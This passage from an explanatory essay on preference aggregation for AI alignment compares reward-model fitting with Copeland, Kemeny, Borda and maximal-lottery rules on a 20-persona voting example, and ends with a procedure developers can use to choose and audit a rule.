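Some developers also need scores for outcomes that no one has voted on. They can describe each outcome by a list of numerical features and compute its score as a weighted sum of them. Ge and colleagues' main result is a proof that fitting these weights in the usual way can break both requirements. This holds for any convex loss of the standard kind, even if every voter gives a full ranking and has preferences that a weighted sum could represent. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* reports an incorrect value in the proof, but correcting it does not change the result.

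Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with one voter and three outcomes that have two features each. Outcome a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), and the voter gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1. The voter prefers c to b, because c scores 0.005 and b scores 0. Suppose the fit must keep the overall size of its weights fixed. Outcome a differs from the other two mainly on the first feature, and these large differences dominate the loss, so nearly all the weight goes to that feature. This gives c a score of about −0.01, which ranks it below b and reverses the voter's preference. With several voters, no explicit limit is necessary, because their disagreements have a similar effect. A large score difference incurs a large loss from the voters who disagree with it.

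Fitting the weights to majority labels instead of individual votes restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if its scores are weighted sums and it uses only the direction of each majority. Sometimes the majorities form a ranking that no weighted sum can produce, so the rule has to reverse one of them. A majority's direction is the same whether it includes 51% of the voters or all of them, so the rule may reverse a unanimous preference.

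The proposed solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the outcome with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum could place there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. The rule meets both requirements, and a computer can apply it by solving many small linear programs. However, if two groups of voters each produce the same ranking, the combined group may produce a different one. A version of the Kemeny rule that considers only rankings a weighted sum can produce avoids this problem but can violate a unanimous preference.

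A developer can't use these results to decide how to break a cycle. The two requirements, like Xiao and colleagues' guarantees, don't constrain the ranking of the 20-persona panel. Leximax Copeland starts from a three-way tie on that panel, so its answer depends on how the developer breaks ties. The case for majority-based rules rests on the panel's other verdicts, because the Copeland and Kemeny rules follow every majority that isn't in a cycle and the Bradley–Terry fit may not.

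Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary fitting method and ask whether a more flexible scoring function or better data would fix it. More flexibility isn't enough, because the score can still contradict a unanimous preference if it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. Better data can help, since they prove that a weighted sum respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space equally and all the differences between compared outcomes have the same length. Majority consistency still fails under these conditions. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* states more generally that balanced data restores the guarantees, but the November 2026 text limits this to unanimous preferences.

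They also doubt that majority consistency is desirable. If 51% of voters want one direction and 49% want another, it requires the scores to follow the larger group entirely, and the scores reverse if two voters in a hundred change sides. A developer might prefer something in between. The objection is fair when a compromise exists, but in a choice between two outcomes, either one scores higher or they score the same.

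*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* takes a third approach. It adds an adjustment to each outcome's weighted sum, keeping the adjustments as small as the requirements allow. When there is a cycle, the method drops enough majority verdicts to break it, without dropping any unanimous ones. One quick way to choose which verdicts to drop is to order the outcomes by their number of majority defeats. This is the Copeland order, so this step still involves choosing a rule. The adjustments exist only for outcomes that people have voted on. On a dataset of real preferences, a version that uses only the weighted sum had 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

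### The case for Borda scores

The main argument on the other side comes from *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which Ariel Procaccia, one of Ge's co-authors, also helped write. It describes a system that helps a non-profit decide which organisation should receive each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 pairwise choices. A separate model of each person predicts how they would rank the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the predictions. The predictions are right on about 90% of pairs, so the question is which rule would still give the same result as the people's true rankings.

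They use the error model behind the statistical case for the Kemeny rule, except that each person has their own true ranking rather than sharing one with everybody. The prediction for each person is a noisy copy of their ranking. The noise most often swaps outcomes that are next to each other in the true ranking and rarely reorders those far apart.

Their first theorem is about Borda scores, counted here as the average number of outcomes that voters rank below a given one. If x leads y by at least 2Tκ log κ, the predicted votes keep x ahead of y with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. Here κ is the number of positions over which the predictions reach their measured accuracy, and T is a constant that depends on that accuracy and on ε, which can be as small as one likes. One person's error moves an outcome only a few places, and independent errors in different people's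 rankings mostly cancel out.

If the predictions order neighbours correctly 90% of the time, the proof gives near-certainty with 20 voters when the required lead is four places. With three outcomes, no lead can exceed two places, and the proof guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore useful for clear differences in a long list, but not for the 20-persona example or for close neighbours in any list.

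The second theorem covers every rule that returns the majority ranking when there is one, including Copeland and Kemeny. For any level of noise and any set of three or more outcomes, Kahng and colleagues construct a large electorate whose true majorities form a ranking, with margins that grow in proportion to the number of voters. The predicted majorities for this electorate almost certainly form a different ranking.

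The panel of 11 and 9 is a small example of their construction. The 11 personas who rank A>B>C place A and B next to each other, while the 9 who rank B>C>A place them at opposite ends. If the predictions order neighbours correctly 80% of the time, they swap A and B for 20% of the larger group but 9% of the smaller one. On average, A loses 2.2 votes and gains 0.8, so its expected share against B falls from 55% to 48%. In a large panel with the same proportions, the Copeland and Kemeny rules would then almost always put B first, although A is the true Condorcet winner.

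The fit puts B first with or without the errors. Borda is robust in that noisy votes usually give the same Borda order as the true votes. However, Borda doesn't recover the true majority ranking, which puts A first in this panel.

The construction also works only for fairly narrow majorities. If a voter prefers x to y, the predictions preserve that order at least as often as they order neighbouring options correctly. If they order neighbours correctly 80% of the time, a majority above 62.5% therefore stays above 50% on average, whatever the rest of the rankings look like. The theorem proves that bad electorates exist, but not that they are common.

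Independent errors can also hide a cycle. In the 20-persona example, the personas who agree with each majority verdict rank its two outcomes next to each other, while those who disagree rank them at opposite ends. Errors swap neighbours more often than outcomes at opposite ends, so they weaken all three majorities. If the predictions order neighbours correctly only two thirds of the time, C's expected share against A falls from 60% to just under 50%, and the expected majorities form the ordinary ranking A>B>C. A developer who finds no cycle in noisy persona votes can't assume that the underlying preferences have none.

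Kahng and colleagues tested the Borda result in simulations with 100 voters and 40 outcomes. They drew the true rankings around one central ranking or around two opposite ones, added errors, and counted how often two outcomes swapped places. Swaps quickly became rare as the true difference in Borda score grew, and there were none at the lowest noise levels with a single central ranking. They didn't run the same tests on the Copeland or Kemeny rule, so the simulations don't show how large Borda's advantage is in practice.

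### Personas make shared errors

The argument for Borda depends on errors being independent, which is more plausible for the food-donation system than for a persona panel. Kahng and colleagues fit a separate model to each person's choices. In a persona panel, one language model usually generates every vote, so a single error about how people feel can affect all of them. In the Korean study described earlier, the profiles moved nearly all the personas in the same direction on some questions.

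Shared errors don't cancel out, and no voting rule can remove them. Suppose the true preferences are those in the 20-persona example, but the language model overestimates the appeal of tax cuts and puts B one place too high in every ranking that doesn't already have it first. The rankings become B>A>C for 8 personas, B>C>A for 7 and C>B>A for 5. B now beats A 20–0 and C 15–5, and C still beats A. The cycle disappears and all three rules return B>C>A, so agreement between the rules is no evidence that the votes are right.

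The food-donation models imitate particular people, whose true rankings could be checked by asking them, but a persona made from census data may not correspond to any particular person. Developers can compare the panel's vote shares with a human survey, but they can't measure each persona's accuracy in the way the theorems require.

Borda scores have a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the error model. The food-donation system explains its recommendations by showing each group's average ranking of an organisation, which people can understand without knowing about cycles. But Halpern and colleagues note the traditional criticism that Borda favours bland options that most people find acceptable over distinctive ones with strong supporters and opponents.

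### When the rules agree

If the votes come from a single random-utility model with the same noise for every outcome, the choice of rule hardly matters. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* to build a system for dilemmas involving self-driving cars. They collected 18 million pairwise choices from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website and fitted a model to each visitor's choices. They then combined the models into one summary model of society's preferences, which the system used to choose between outcomes.

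The outcome with the highest utility in the summary model provably wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for moving up in someone's ranking. Borda, Copeland and choosing the outcome with the most first places all qualify. This is because, if x has a higher utility than y, any ranking with x above y is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped, so x has an advantage on anything such a rule could count.

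The voting rules agree here because the summary model can't contain a cycle. If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to the 20-persona panel and then simulates votes from it, the expected majorities follow the fitted scores, and every rule puts B first. The fit removes the 13–7 majority for A over B before any voting rule is applied, so developers who summarise first have in effect already chosen the fit as their rule.

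*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) appears to show that different rules agree on real data. The study compared four versions of Meta's Llama models trained on human preferences. One was trained only on the preferences of a panel of 145 people, drawn by lot to match the US population. The others were trained on the preferences of a ready-made US sample, on everyone's preferences equally, or on everyone's preferences weighted by their chance of selection. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the answers of these four models and an untrained one on 3,000 questions, five times each. Six methods of combining the 15,000 rankings, including Bradley–Terry, Borda, "Copeland" and Kemeny, put the five models in the same order, with the panel of 145 first.

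The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it appears. The study's "Copeland" score is the number of individual votes a model won minus the number it lost. It ranges from −15,358 to 13,762, whereas a true Copeland score for five models can't exceed 4. Votes won minus votes lost is a rescaled Borda score, so it had to give the same ranking as Borda. Another of the six, the Mallows model, finds the Kemeny ranking by definition. The study also used a single judge, whose repeated rankings were very similar, and it compared trained models instead of states of the world. It shows that the rules can agree when there is a clear order, but it doesn't test them on a population with conflicting values.

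### Leaving the cycle unbroken

A developer can also have the model pick an outcome at random instead of using a ranking. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that, if one outcome is drawn from it and another from any other lottery, the expected margin between them never favours the second.

In a single three-outcome cycle, the lottery picks each outcome with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 20-persona example, the margins are 10 for B over C, 4 for C over A and 6 for A over B, so the lottery picks A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. Against B, it wins by 6 votes when it picks A and loses by 10 when it picks C, so its expected margin is 0.5 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 0. The expected margin is also zero against A and C.

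Maximal lotteries have several advantages. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, gets a probability of 100%. Exact copies of an outcome share its probability without changing the probabilities of other outcomes, although Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the result. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) cites a proof that no other probabilistic rule satisfies a certain pair of consistency axioms. Developers can also train towards the lottery directly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that Nash learning from human feedback, the game between two models described in the first section, implements maximal lotteries.

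There is also a welfare argument for maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues compare the average utility that each method delivers in the worst case with the best possible average. They assume that each person answers one comparison, with noise that follows the Bradley–Terry formula. When people's choices depend strongly on utility, the worst-case loss is at least about twice as large for ordinary Bradley–Terry training as for maximal lotteries, which achieve the best guarantee of any method.

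The main drawback of the lottery is that the developer no longer has a utility target. If the model must choose between A and B, the lottery picks A every time. It also picks B over C and C over A, so the model's choices still form a cycle. Unlike a model that follows a utility function, such a model might pay a little to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up where it started with less money.

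The probabilities are not a substitute for utilities. Ranking the outcomes by probability gives A>C>B, which agrees with only 26 of the panel's 60 votes, 10 fewer than the Kemeny ranking. C ranks above B, even though the panel prefers B to C 15–5, because A's majority over B is larger than C's over A.

A lottery also gives different answers to the same question, which may be acceptable when choosing a joke but not when choosing a policy. Its probabilities can also change a lot after a small change in opinion. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that small shifts in the population can move the lottery even if no majority reverses. In the example, if one persona switches from C>A>B to A>B>C, the cycle remains but B's probability falls from 20% to 10%.

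### A procedure for developers

One way to choose between rules is to pick the one that gives the most repeatable results. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) divides the voters into two groups at random, applies each rule to both groups, and selects the rule whose two rankings differ least. On simulated votes, this method selected the Kemeny rule when the votes followed that rule's error model, and a random-utility fit when they followed a random-utility model. On real reviews of telescope proposals, Borda was more consistent than the Kemeny rule, although the search for each Kemeny ranking had a 15-minute limit.

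The method is less helpful in a close cycle. If a developer splits the 20 personas into two halves of ten, the two Kemeny rankings disagree on an average of 1.7 of the three pairs, and the two Bradley–Terry rankings on 2.0. Two random rankings would disagree on 1.5. Any type of persona overrepresented in one half is underrepresented in the other, which tends to make the two rankings disagree. Berker and colleagues count a tie as half a disagreement, so a rule that tied everything would also score 1.5 and appear better than both Kemeny and Bradley–Terry.

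They also want the rule chosen by a fixed method so that a powerful person can't change it to get a preferred result. The same risk exists with persona panels. A developer who wanted the tax cut to win could report the fit, one who wanted the hospital could report the Kemeny ranking, and one who wanted the wetland could add a second hospital and use the Copeland rule.

A developer can reduce this freedom, and find out where it matters, by following these steps:

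1. Before collecting votes, fix the list of outcomes, merge near-copies and write down which rule will set the target.
2. Have the same personas vote on every pair, or on every pair of a smaller set, and test which cycles are larger than sampling noise and position bias would produce.
3. Run all three rules on the same votes, with equal weight on every pair, since uneven sampling can change the fitted order.
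4. List every pair on which the rules differ, with its vote share. Also list the pairs on which the chosen target contradicts the majority, because the rules can agree with each other and still overrule most of the panel.
5. Repeat the calculation with individual outcomes left out, and mark any pair whose order changes.

In the 20-persona example, the list in step 4 would include all three pairs, because the Copeland rule ties A, B and C. The most important pair is A and B, which the fit and the Kemeny ranking put in opposite orders. The pair A and C also needs a note, because both rankings put A above C although 12 personas prefer C. The pair B and C is the safest, with a 15–5 majority and the same order in both rankings.

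If a listed pair is unlikely to matter to the trained model's decisions, the developer can use the rule from step 1 and publish the list. If the pair might affect an important decision, the developer can ask real people the same question, or give the two outcomes equal utility and have the model refer that choice to a human.
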